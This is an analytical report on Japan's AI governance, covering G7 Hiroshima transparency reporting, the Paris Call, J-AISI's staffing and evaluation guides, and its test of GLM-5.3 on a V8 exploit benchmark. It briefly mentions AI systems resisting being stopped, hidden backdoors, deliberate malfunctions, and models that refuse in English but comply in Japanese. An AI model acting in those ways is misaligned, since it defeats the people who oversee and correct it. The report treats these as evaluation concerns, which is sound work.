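Much of the growth comes from organisations that do not build advanced models, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. The increase looks like the result of a national recruitment drive. Japanese organisations filed nine reports in 2025 and eight in 2026.

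Renewal has been less consistent. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not published a new report by the end of November 2026, more than a year after each one's last report. The nine include Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which had all pledged in May to use the new version.

The register does not include Meta, xAI (the maker of Grok) or any Chinese developer. Voluntary schemes tend to attract companies that are already fairly willing to explain themselves, so this one would have been little help when X failed to answer the Cabinet Office's questions about Grok.

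### Anthropic and NEC answer the same questions

Two reports from April 2025 show how differently companies can fill in the same form. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and NEC, a Japanese electronics company that sells AI mainly to other businesses, each published a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| Question | Anthropic | NEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
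| How do you define and classify risks? | Refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website | Classifies risks by how data moves through a system's life, and adds them to a company-wide list where necessary |
| How do you reduce harmful bias? | Refers readers to the Hub for training data and test results | Inspects systems before shipment with its own dataset for detecting bias, and uses guardrails to catch bias in outputs |
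| How do users know they are dealing with AI? | Tells them in marketing, at sign-up and in its terms, reminds them in conversation that Claude can make mistakes, and advises developers | Prepares a licence agreement for each model and system |
| Do you share information about incidents? | Refers readers to the Hub, and has agreed to share threat information within an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum | Reports problems to the customer concerned, but not to the public |

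More than 30 of Anthropic's 39 answers only direct readers to other Anthropic pages. This saves the company from repeating itself, and the linked documents may well contain more than NEC's whole report. But Anthropic can change those pages at any time, so a reader who wants to hold the company to what it told the OECD in April 2025 has to work out what the pages contained then.

NEC wrote fuller answers, particularly on who does what inside the company, but many of the rules it describes are confidential. For example, an outsider can learn that NEC has a dataset for detecting bias, but not what NEC counts as bias or how often its systems fail the test.

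The answers about users are easier to check, since anyone can open Claude and look for the reminder that it makes mistakes. NEC's answer seems less substantial, but its direct customers are companies with legal departments, which do read licence agreements. The employee or member of the public who talks to the system may never see those agreements.

Neither company discussed culture or local norms in its answers on risk, bias and users. NEC mentioned differences between countries only when discussing intellectual property law. Anthropic said it uses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles, to better align its models with human values. It did not say whose values those were, and no question required it to. This is a missed opportunity, because Anthropic has had to choose whose values to use to train Claude. Both companies filed new reports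 in October 2026.

### What the OECD learned from the first reports

The OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses reports from 20 organisations, ranging from multinational technology companies to small advisory firms and educational institutions.

The differences between Anthropic and NEC were fairly typical. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, reports that consumer-facing companies tended to publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger technology firms focused more on society-wide risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards.

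Most organisations told users about AI through their policies and the design of their products. Watermarks and similar technical markers were much less common, and mainly larger firms were trying them out. Many organisations worked with governments and universities, but fewer had developed relationships with civil society groups.

These findings come from companies that chose to report on themselves. If a company reported that it attacks its own models to find weaknesses, the analysis cannot show how hard the company tried. The sample is too small and mixed to represent the industry, but it is useful for learning which practices companies consider worth mentioning. Because the questionnaire did not ask about local norms, a company's failure to mention them is weak evidence about what it does in private.

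### Whether a shared code brings norms together

One purpose of the Hiroshima AI Process is interoperability, which means letting different national rules work together. For example, if Germany and Canada accept the same kind of documentation about bias testing, a Japanese company that sells recruitment software in both countries can prepare it once, even if the two countries set different penalties or allow different uses.

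Countries can make their approaches to AI governance interoperable without agreeing on everything. The G7's Code explicitly lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way, so Japan can use guidelines while the European Union uses binding law. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa still saw the G7's wider framework as a promising sign of international alignment on responsible AI development.

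Some evidence suggests that companies' risk management is converging. The OECD found that the approaches in the first reports generally fitted frameworks such as its own AI principles and the EU's AI Act. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also noted how much the companies emphasized EU legislation. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of global companies to follow EU rules elsewhere because running several systems is inconvenient. If this effect explains the convergence, a binding European law probably did more to align companies' practices than the voluntary code did, and the reports only revealed the result.

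Interoperability also has limited legal benefit for companies. The OECD warns participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, or as equivalent to compliance. The hypothetical recruitment company could therefore reuse its notes, but each country's regulator could still ask for something else.

The Code does not change national norms about a model's manner. Japan could ask for more formality towards elderly users and another G7 country could ask for less, and both requests would be consistent with all eleven actions. If chatbots still behave very similarly in the two countries, that is probably because one company trained the same model for both.

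The G7 could easily make these choices more visible by adding a question about how a company decides on its models' default behaviour and whether that behaviour differs by country or language. Even if a company answered that it uses one standard everywhere, Japanese officials would learn that it had not set separate defaults for Japan. Adding the question would not require anyone to agree on a common view of friendship with machines.

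### Are unverified reports worth having?

CAIDP belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process's community of partner organisations, and it welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step towards accountability. But in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It wanted enforceable rules, including a ban on AI systems that violate human rights and an obligation to terminate any system that escapes human control.

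Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that the process had value for companies internally and externally, and that its flexibility allowed very different organisations to take part. But they also found that this flexibility made the reports hard to compare and left it unclear who should read them and why.

Participants told the OECD that preparing a report clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to one another. They said it also let companies compare themselves with their peers. Some said they used reporting to reassure clients, prepare for future regulation, or signal to governments that they accepted international norms.

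These benefits are plausible, and the internal ones could make AI safer. For example, an engineer who has to explain to a lawyer how the company handles incidents may find that no one is responsible for them. But the evidence comes from the companies, which also get most of the benefits, and none of the benefits depends on the public being able to trust the answers.

Participants also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits to a weakness would look worse than one that hides it, at least while nobody checks. But soft law relies on reputation, and a company's reputation can hardly suffer if readers cannot tell a good report from a poor one. Checking a few factual answers each year would reduce the problem without a ranking. The OECD already reserves the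 right to request additional information, so these checks would not need an entirely new procedure, though they would need staff and the G7's support.

The reports are currently most useful where a company makes a specific public claim that others can test. For example, a researcher could ask a companion app many times whether it is human and compare its answers with what its maker told the OECD.

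### The Friends Group and the planned summit

Japan has worked to expand the process beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. A Partners' Community of companies and other organisations followed in February 2025. By October 2025 the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt, which had recently joined, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Partners' Community had 26 members.

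The Friends Group had 66 countries and regions and 38 partners, by CAIDP's count, when it met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. The group announced an Action Plan 2026 at the closing ceremony.

This is a considerable diplomatic achievement for a government that avoids binding rules at home. Countries with very different legal systems can join because they don't have to pass a law to do so. For the same reason, membership is only limited evidence that a country's organisations take part. The reports published in October and November 2026 came from organisations in only nine countries, so most countries in the group do not yet have a company that has reported under the new version.

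Japan now wants to host an AI summit. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi mentioned this aim on 9 November 2026, when she joined an AI security meeting online at the French government's invitation. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she hopes to hold the summit early but gives no date.

Takaichi told the meeting that the most advanced AI was creating new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. She argued that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders, and that they should discuss how to support innovation while dealing with the risks. The G7 had touched on loss of control in 2023 when it listed models that copy themselves, but a Japanese prime minister naming it directly shows that the government now takes it much more seriously.

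### Did Japan sign the Paris Call?

The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and AI companies. Official sources disagree about whether Japan signed it.

*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the next day, lists the same six. A photo caption in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on a German news site about Japan, says explicitly that Takaichi had not signed.

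But the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the original six. Its publisher, the Dutch government, is itself a signatory.

Japan probably signed, perhaps slightly later than the others. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements and that it was updating the list, which would explain why a list from the following day was longer. The Dutch version also includes a reference to verification that appears in the host's own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but is missing from the Canadian version. But the Dutch list omits the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which both the Canadian government and Stanciuc named as a signatory, so it isn't just the Canadian list with additions. Jiji Press did not mention a signature in its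 report on Takaichi's remarks. A statement from the Japanese government would confirm whether it signed.

If Japan signed, it committed to little that conflicts with its existing approach. The signatories named the Hiroshima process among the efforts they were building on, and the Call sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak.

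The Call goes further than the OECD's questionnaire in some respects. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare than they are in the Hiroshima reports. Developers will also support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Companies will have considerable influence over when that condition is met, but an outside test could show whether a model behaves as its developer claims, if governments have people who can run one.

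## Safety: what the Japan AI Safety Institute means by it and tests

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) would run such a test in Japan. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state in which a human-centric approach keeps AI safe and fair to reduce risks to society, which can be physical, psychological or economic. The definition also requires privacy, security against flaws and attacks, and enough transparency for people to verify a system.

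This definition of safety covers a warehouse robot that breaks someone's arm, a chatbot that deepens a user's depression and a screening system that unfairly denies a tenant a flat. It would also cover the Osaka man's attachment to his chatbot, if the attachment did him psychological harm.

Many researchers use "AI safety" for a narrower set of dangers, mainly severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, and loss of control over AI systems. J-AISI's definition is broad enough to cover severe misuse as a physical risk, but it doesn't mention loss of control. A model could be fair, protect privacy and be well documented, yet still resist when someone tries to stop it in the middle of a task. Conversely, a chatbot that confuses elderly users with jargon falls short of J-AISI's standards without risking a catastrophe.

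Britain and the United States have moved towards the narrower meaning. The British institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its focus to cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan for strengthening J-AISI. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, with more emphasis on competitiveness and national security. J-AISI has kept its name and its broad definition, and the government is adding security work. A single entry in the plan's roadmap to fiscal 2028 covers tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

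### Thirty people and twelve ministries

J-AISI's secretariat is part of the IPA, a technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In an overview from July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) counts 12 participating ministries and agencies and five related organisations, including the IPA and the research institute RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee under J-AISI's director assesses its projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, holds the post part-time and is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

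In March 2026 J-AISI had about 30 staff, including part-timers. It estimated that the British institute had about 200 and that CAISI and the EU's AI Office had about 60 each. The funding gap was even larger. The Cabinet Office listed 380 million yen for J-AISI from one supplementary budget, while the British institute had initial funding of £100 million, or about 20 billion yen.

The government has promised to close the gap, with several different targets:

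- **19 December 2025:** Prime Minister Takaichi tells ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain.
- **23 December 2025:** In the first AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet promises to double the staff immediately.
- **7 April 2026:** The Cabinet Office counts 31 staff, including people who also hold posts elsewhere. Its roadmap has 60 as the first step and 100 as the next, by fiscal 2028.

It is unclear how much progress J-AISI has made since then. In July the government was still promising to expand it. Money is probably no longer the main obstacle, since the government set aside 8.8 billion yen in the next supplementary budget to strengthen J-AISI. Some of that pays another institute to study robots that work alongside people.

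Hiring is harder. J-AISI says in its annual report that AI specialists are scarce everywhere and that limits on civil servants' terms of employment make recruitment difficult. A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has proposed letting J-AISI pay more than the civil service does. In the meantime, the Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend J-AISI staff, provisionally 13 people, for one or two years each. CSIS criticised the Cabinet Office's own reliance on such short loans. They can fill administrative posts quickly, but someone who has just learned to test models well will soon have to leave.

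J-AISI also admits that its layers of governance make it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly, which is awkward because Japan's whole approach to AI relies on responding quickly. It calls itself a virtual organisation, whose many member bodies have different rules for handling information.

In April the Cabinet Office was much blunter, writing that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or to evaluate models, and had produced only guides for companies. The National Institute of Informatics had created a dataset for making Japanese models' outputs safer, which J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also did not examine models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's political thinking. Some of this is now out of date, because J-AISI published tests of several models in October.

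### The ten evaluation perspectives

J-AISI's main guide is for companies that develop or provide systems based on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The current version, 1.10, published in March 2025, added material on systems that handle images and sound as well as text. The guide has ten perspectives, each with a state that a company should aim for, as summarised in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). The last column gives a hypothetical example of each perspective applied to a companion app.

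| Perspective | What a company should aim for | What it could mean for the man in Osaka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic output | The system can control harmful information and offensive language | The app won't help him hurt a neighbour |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Something checks facts, and users make their own decisions | The app doesn't exploit his loneliness to sell him an upgrade |
| Fairness and inclusion | Outputs contain no harmful bias and are easy for everyone to understand | The app explains things plainly if he is old or reads slowly |
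| High-risk and unintended use | People stay safe even if they use the system for something risky or unplanned | The app responds safely if he treats it as his doctor |
| Privacy | Protection matches the sensitivity of the data | What he says about his sister stays private |
| Security | Attackers can't extract secrets, alter the system or shut it down | A hacker can't read his conversations |
| Explainability | People can confirm the reasons for an output, as far as is technically reasonable | The maker can find out where a piece of advice came from |
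| Robustness | The system gives stable output despite errors and hostile inputs | A typing mistake doesn't produce a bizarre reply |
| Data quality | Data is in a suitable state and its history is properly managed | The maker knows what conversations the model learned from |
| Verifiability | People can check the system at every stage from training to use | An outside tester can examine the app after an update |

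A tester can assess the chatbot on the first few perspectives by talking to it, but can't find out that way where its training data came from. The perspectives can also conflict. Keeping full records of the man's conversations would make the app easier to verify, but it would also give a thief more to steal.

Experts interviewed by J-AISI's task force wanted it to rank risks rather than treat them equally. This seems right, because a company with two engineers and ten perspectives to test will have to choose where to start. For a companion app, manipulation is probably more urgent than garbled input.

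J-AISI's other main guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The purpose is to let developers and providers see from an attacker's point of view whether their defences work. According to Akinai (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, J-AISI published the guide in September 2024 and added a worked example in March 2025, based on a system that looks up documents before it answers.

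### How a principle becomes a score

A company can agree with all ten perspectives without knowing how to test for them. J-AISI recognised that turning its guides into tests takes specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error, so it released a free tool in September 2025. The tool comes with source code and test data that companies can adapt. The Cabinet Office says NEC and other contractors built it.

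Take the aim that users should make their own decisions. A company that makes a companion app might turn it into a test like this:

1. It narrows the aim to something it can observe, for example that the chatbot must not pressure a user to keep talking.
2. It writes a message in which this could go wrong. A user says that he is going to stop chatting early tonight and ring his sister.
3. It sets a rule for marking. A reply fails if it tries to make him feel guilty or afraid about leaving.
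4. It writes 50 variations of the message, collects the replies, and has a person or another model mark each one.
5. It counts the passes. If 45 of the 50 replies pass, the score is 90%.

With only 50 messages, that score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, even if the messages are a fair sample of what users write. It also depends on who does the marking. A model doing the marking might miss a subtle reproach that a Japanese reader would notice at once, and the company would not find out unless it compared the model's marks with a person's.

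The number also can't be interpreted until someone decides what is good enough. About ten companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, joined the task force that tried the tool, and J-AISI's summary lists the lack of clear thresholds as a reason staff hesitate to approve generative AI. The companies also found too few ready-made tests for particular uses. They wanted tests of longer conversations, several models marking the answers to offset one another's biases, and better coverage of matters specific to Japan, such as public morality and risks to particular age groups.

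Longer conversations seem the most important of these for a companion app. Dependence develops over weeks, so a chatbot could pass every test that uses only one message while a user gradually stopped seeing other people.

Some of the experts hoped that companies could use test results as evidence that they had taken reasonable care. If Japanese courts accepted such evidence, the tool would have some legal weight even though it is voluntary. Setting thresholds would also become more urgent, because a judge would need to know whether a score of 90% showed reasonable care.

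### GLM-5.3 and the misleading first result

In October 2026 J-AISI published tests of its own, and one of them nearly went badly wrong. It tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's internal numbers and run it on their own computers, without going through a service the developer controls. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the test in detail.

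J-AISI used a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model writes attack code and submits it to a tool that runs the code and scores what it can do from 0 to 16. A score of 16 means that an attacker could run any program in the test environment. Testing working code provides much stronger evidence than a model's description of an attack.

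On the first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, well below its predecessor GLM-5.2's 2.80. This was odd, because others had reported that the new model was better at such attacks. J-AISI's testers checked the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. They changed three settings that governed how the model reasoned and how much of its earlier reasoning it received back at each step, then tested both GLM models again.

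| Model | First average | Average with new settings | Tasks at the top level with new settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |

The new result is close to Z.ai's published figure of about 8.7. CAISI reported about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, whereas J-AISI allowed one. J-AISI changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which mattered.

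It also listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 5.22, the same figure as in its 2 October report. It apparently did not retest Opus with the new settings, so GLM-5.3's lead over Opus is less certain than its lead over GLM-5.2.

If J-AISI had stopped at the first result, it would have told Japanese companies that a capable attack tool was nearly harmless. It now warns that a model may have an ability that a particular test missed, especially when attackers can change the set-up as they like. Tests can also overstate the danger. J-AISI ran V8 without a real browser's other protections, and the model may have read about these flaws in training, so a high score does not show that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary person's computer or discover new flaws.

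On 2 October J-AISI concluded that advanced attack skills had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. On 30 October it published results for GLM-5.3, which had been available since August. J-AISI did well to revise its view within a month, but anyone could have been using the model in the meantime.

Tests like this are not very expensive. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and an estimated $679 in usage fees. The difficult part was having someone who found 0.61 suspicious and knew where to look.

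### Testing models in more than one language

J-AISI also tests models jointly with institutes abroad. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it.

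In a joint testing exercise, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. The Cabinet Office credits J-AISI with leading the network's work on these exercises. The second exercise was about improving ways to test models across languages. The members first described it in February 2025 and reported on it in detail that June. The third dealt with agents, and its report came out in July 2025.

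The language exercise addressed a problem for Japan, which relies heavily on models that American companies train. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in Japanese if its post-training included few Japanese examples of what to refuse, and testing only in English would not detect this.

An English safety test needs more than translation to work in Japanese. A prompt about stealing someone's social security number makes little sense in Japan, which has a different identification system, and a model might handle it well simply because the prompt looks foreign. Marking the answers is also difficult. In Japanese, "that would be a little difficult" is often a firm refusal, but a marker that reads it literally could count it as willingness to help. Two institutes could then give different scores to models that behaved in the same way, which is a good reason to compare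 their methods before comparing results between countries.

J-AISI has continued this work with South Korea. On 8 and 9 October 2026, about 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries' institutes held their first joint technical workshop, where they discussed how to account for different languages and cultures in evaluations. Akinai notes that J-AISI's announcement contained no specific plans for joint work.

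In February 2026 the network's members published a document on what they agree and disagree about. Among other things, they agreed that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. Testing whether a model can help a criminal requires trying as hard as possible to draw out bad behaviour, while testing what ordinary users experience requires ordinary messages. Using one test for the other purpose would give a misleading answer.

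### What access Japan has to the most capable models

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but testing a closed model before release requires the developer's consent. J-AISI has signed memoranda with two American developers.

The first memorandum of cooperation was signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The two sides agreed to exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of models, and to support work on tools and benchmarks that other countries could use (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). The second, signed with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, is slightly more tentative because its purpose is to explore possible cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026).

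J-AISI does not mention access to unreleased models in either summary. The Cabinet Office evidently hopes for more, since in its April plan it wanted J-AISI to test new products from companies that had signed memoranda. The ruling party's committee had already called for J-AISI to become a body that developers around the world ask to evaluate their models before release.

The second AI Basic Plan, in July, made this work official. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to evaluate frontier AI proactively for threats to national security, assess technical controls such as guardrails, and study how well models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. Ministries are supposed to use the results to improve their rules and guidelines. If that happens, it will strengthen soft law considerably, because officials could base a request to a company on their own test instead of a news report.

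But an instruction from the Japanese government to J-AISI does not require an American company to hand over a model, and the AI Promotion Act gives the government no power to demand one.

Japan has had some access to a very capable model, though for a different purpose. Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding flaws in software, to about 50 companies and organisations because of fears that people would use it for cyberattacks. In June 2026 it gave access to about 150 more. *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama as saying that the new group included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. The purpose was defensive, as the title of *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (Asia News Network, 2026) indicates.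 It is unclear whether J-AISI's own testers have used the model.

A bank that uses Mythos to find security flaws in its software may learn very little about how Mythos behaves when someone tries to misuse it. The bank also receives the model after Anthropic has made its main training choices, whereas a government that tests a model before release can still ask the developer to change it.

Britain is in a stronger position. Its AI minister confirmed that it will keep early access to the latest models for safety testing, after reports that the White House had restricted that access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Those reports suggest that even a well-staffed institute depends partly on the American government's goodwill. Japan plans to ask American AI companies for early access to information about software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews'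 *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. This would help Japan repair its systems sooner, but it is asking for what the models find, not for access to the models.

### Does J-AISI test a model's manner?

Most of J-AISI's work, including its cyber tests, has little to do with whether a chatbot should behave as a tool or a companion. Among the ten perspectives, the one on manipulation is the most relevant, since a chatbot that presents itself as a devoted friend may influence people more easily.

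Two newer projects come closer still. In JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan, one of eight working groups is studying the risks of dialogue with AI. In October 2026, J-AISI also added education to the fields in which it is trying out safety evaluations. As Akinai notes, J-AISI now lists emotional dependence among the risks of generative AI in schools, along with "metacognitive laziness", which roughly means that pupils stop monitoring their own thinking because the AI does it for them.

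So J-AISI takes the relationship between people and chatbots seriously as a possible source of harm. Suppose one chatbot tells the Osaka man it is happy to be his friend and asks after his sister, while another politely reminds him that it is software and also asks after her. Both could pass a test for dependence, and J-AISI would have no reason to prefer either, although the man might feel very differently about them.

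This choice is partly sensible. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help someone make a weapon, so a tester can mark such a reply as wrong without consulting the public. There is no similar agreement about whether a chatbot should act like a friend. In the communications ministry's survey, far more Japanese respondents called generative AI a tool than a friend. If a government institute failed a chatbot for being too warm, it would impose one group's taste on the others.

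J-AISI could still measure a model's manner without grading it. It could send the same 200 messages about loneliness to several popular chatbots, in Japanese and in English, and publish how often each one called itself a friend, mentioned that it was software or suggested talking to someone else. Ministries, schools and app makers could then choose the defaults they wanted. The chatbots' developers would also learn whether their models behave differently in Japanese, which some may not know.

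In a note to its April plan, the Cabinet Office says that J-AISI will also consider guidelines that AI can read, "like Constitutional AI", Anthropic's training method. J-AISI's existing guides list what companies should check, but a developer could use an AI-readable guideline directly in post-training. Whatever J-AISI wrote in it about friendship or dependence could then affect how a model replies.

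## Human-centred AI: the official Japanese view of AI's role

J-AISI would need a view of what AI should be to people before it could write a guideline on how a model should handle friendship or dependence. The Japanese government has had such a view since 2019 and has revised it since. The revisions are easy to miss in English because official translators have translated some of the important words differently from one document to the next.

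### A tool people should not depend on too much

In March 2019 the Japanese government adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, a Cabinet Office document drafted by a council of 25 people, mostly from universities and large companies. "Human-centric" means roughly that AI should serve people's rights, abilities and well-being, and that people remain responsible for it.

The council started from three values. They are human dignity, diversity and inclusion (people with different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being), and sustainability, which covers social inequality as well as the environment. It then set out seven principles:

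| Principle | What the council asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe fundamental rights, and should expand people's abilities |
| Education and literacy | Everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science |
| Privacy | Protection should match the sensitivity of the data, and people should have a real say in how others use it |
| Security | Society should weigh benefits against risks, and avoid relying on only a few types of AI |
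| Fair competition | No dominant country or company should use its position to collect data unfairly |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI should not discriminate unjustifiably, and people should learn when and how others are using it |
| Innovation | Researchers should work across borders and fields, and the government should remove regulatory obstacles |

The council called AI a tool when discussing dignity and again in its human-centric principle. It expected AI to replace some human labour as well as assist people, so "human-centric" did not mean keeping every job for humans. It also said that people must decide for themselves how to use AI, and that those who develop, supply and use a system should be responsible for the consequences.

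It also warned twice against over-dependence on AI. It said society should not use AI to control people's behaviour, or pursue efficiency and convenience so far that people relied on AI too much. The main remedy it proposed was education.

The council was probably not thinking of people like the man in Osaka, since the chatbots of 2019 were much poorer companions. Its warning better fits a clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends. It can be stretched to cover loneliness, but the council gave no test for how much dependence is too much, and some dependence is harmless, such as that of the many people in Tokyo who can't change trains without an app.

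### Article 9: an ethics code for AI itself

Two years earlier, Japan's main academic society for AI researchers, JSAI, had gone further. The first eight articles of *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) are ordinary professional ethics. Members promise to contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, be fair, keep AI under control, act with integrity, warn the public of dangers and listen to society. Article 9 requires AI to follow the same policies as the members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society", meaning human society.

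Article 9 sets a condition for membership but doesn't guarantee that an AI meeting it will become a member. It also doesn't define "quasi-member".

Some of the articles would suit a chatbot quite well, since it could avoid false claims, explain its limitations truthfully and protect people's privacy. Others are stranger when applied to an AI. Article 5 would require it to help keep AI under control, presumably including itself. Article 7 would require it to warn all of society about a danger it had found, and most developers would be alarmed to see a model do that on its own initiative.

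The drafters did not intend anyone to apply the article straight away. According to JSAI's detailed report, Matsuo, who chaired the society's ethics committee, said at a public debate in May 2017 that the technology did not exist yet and that the article was for the high-level AI of the future. Matsuo (2017) explained that the guidelines were reflexive, meaning that they also apply to what researchers make by following them, and compared this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The committee wanted people to ask what it means to be a member of society, and what it would mean for an AI to comply with a code of ethics.

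In the same debate, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo distinguished between the ethics of researchers, the ethics of developing and using AI, and "ethical AI", meaning AI that itself behaves morally. The guidelines mostly address researchers. Only Article 9 is about ethical AI, which makes it the closest thing in early Japanese AI ethics to a behaviour specification. Developers now train models to follow such documents, so the article has become more practical than its drafters expected.

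Danit Gal, who represented an ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE, asked the panel whether the Japanese should consider giving AI rights and obligations if they see it as a future partner and a possible member of society. According to JSAI's summary, Matsuo replied that Japanese culture tends to treat AI as a partner, and gave reasons from fiction and religion. Another panellist thought AI needed recognition as a legal person. When Gal asked about freedom of expression, panellists answered that an AI partner would deserve it, and that an AI member of society would have to be able to communicate to fulfil its responsibilities.

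This was one evening's discussion among ten panellists, and JSAI does not speak for the government. The idea was not unique to Japan either. Matsuo mentioned that the EU was discussing legal personhood for robots, and the European Parliament had just asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots.

Matsuo, Ema and two of the other panellists later sat on the council that drafted the 2019 principles, which contain nothing like Article 9. The council may have thought the idea did not belong in a document written mainly for legislators and officials, or most of its members may have disliked it. Either way, the council called AI a tool even though some of its members knew the idea well.

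### From tool to actor

In its July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office describes AI as evolving from a tool that supports people's work into an "entity" that can make and carry out decisions for organisations and society. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) uses the word "agent" instead. The ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* similarly describes AI as shifting "from a mere tool to an actor that carries out tasks".

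The word in the Cabinet Office's Japanese draft of the plan is *shutai* (主体), roughly someone or something that acts on its own account. Officials routinely use it for companies, public bodies and others that act, and elsewhere the same draft calls a model's developer a *kaihatsu shutai*, or "development actor". Applying the word to AI therefore doesn't necessarily give AI the status of a human subject, which is how Japanese philosophers use the term.

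The plan's term for human agency, *jinteki shutaisei* (人的主体性), comes from the same word, *shutai*, so the connection is clearer in Japanese than in English. Officials want people to remain *shutai* as AI, in their view, becomes one too.

The Cabinet Office defines human agency as the capacity to be accountable for decisions. It lists five main components: the ability to set goals, judgement and critical thinking, accountability, non-cognitive skills, and a sense of self-worth. A working group developed the list in early 2026, and the Cabinet Office explained it in an April discussion paper. Setting goals means finding and pursuing one's own questions, since AI can supply much of the knowledge. Non-cognitive skills include empathy, perseverance and resilience. The group included self-worth because people may lose their sense of purpose if AI outdoes them at one thing after another. It noted,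 however, that people still play Othello long after AI beat the human champions.

The group also named one kind of dependence "AI shallow thinking", in which someone reads a thorough and plausible answer, feels they have thought about the matter enough, and passes the answer on as their own. The group worried most about children who grow up doing this.

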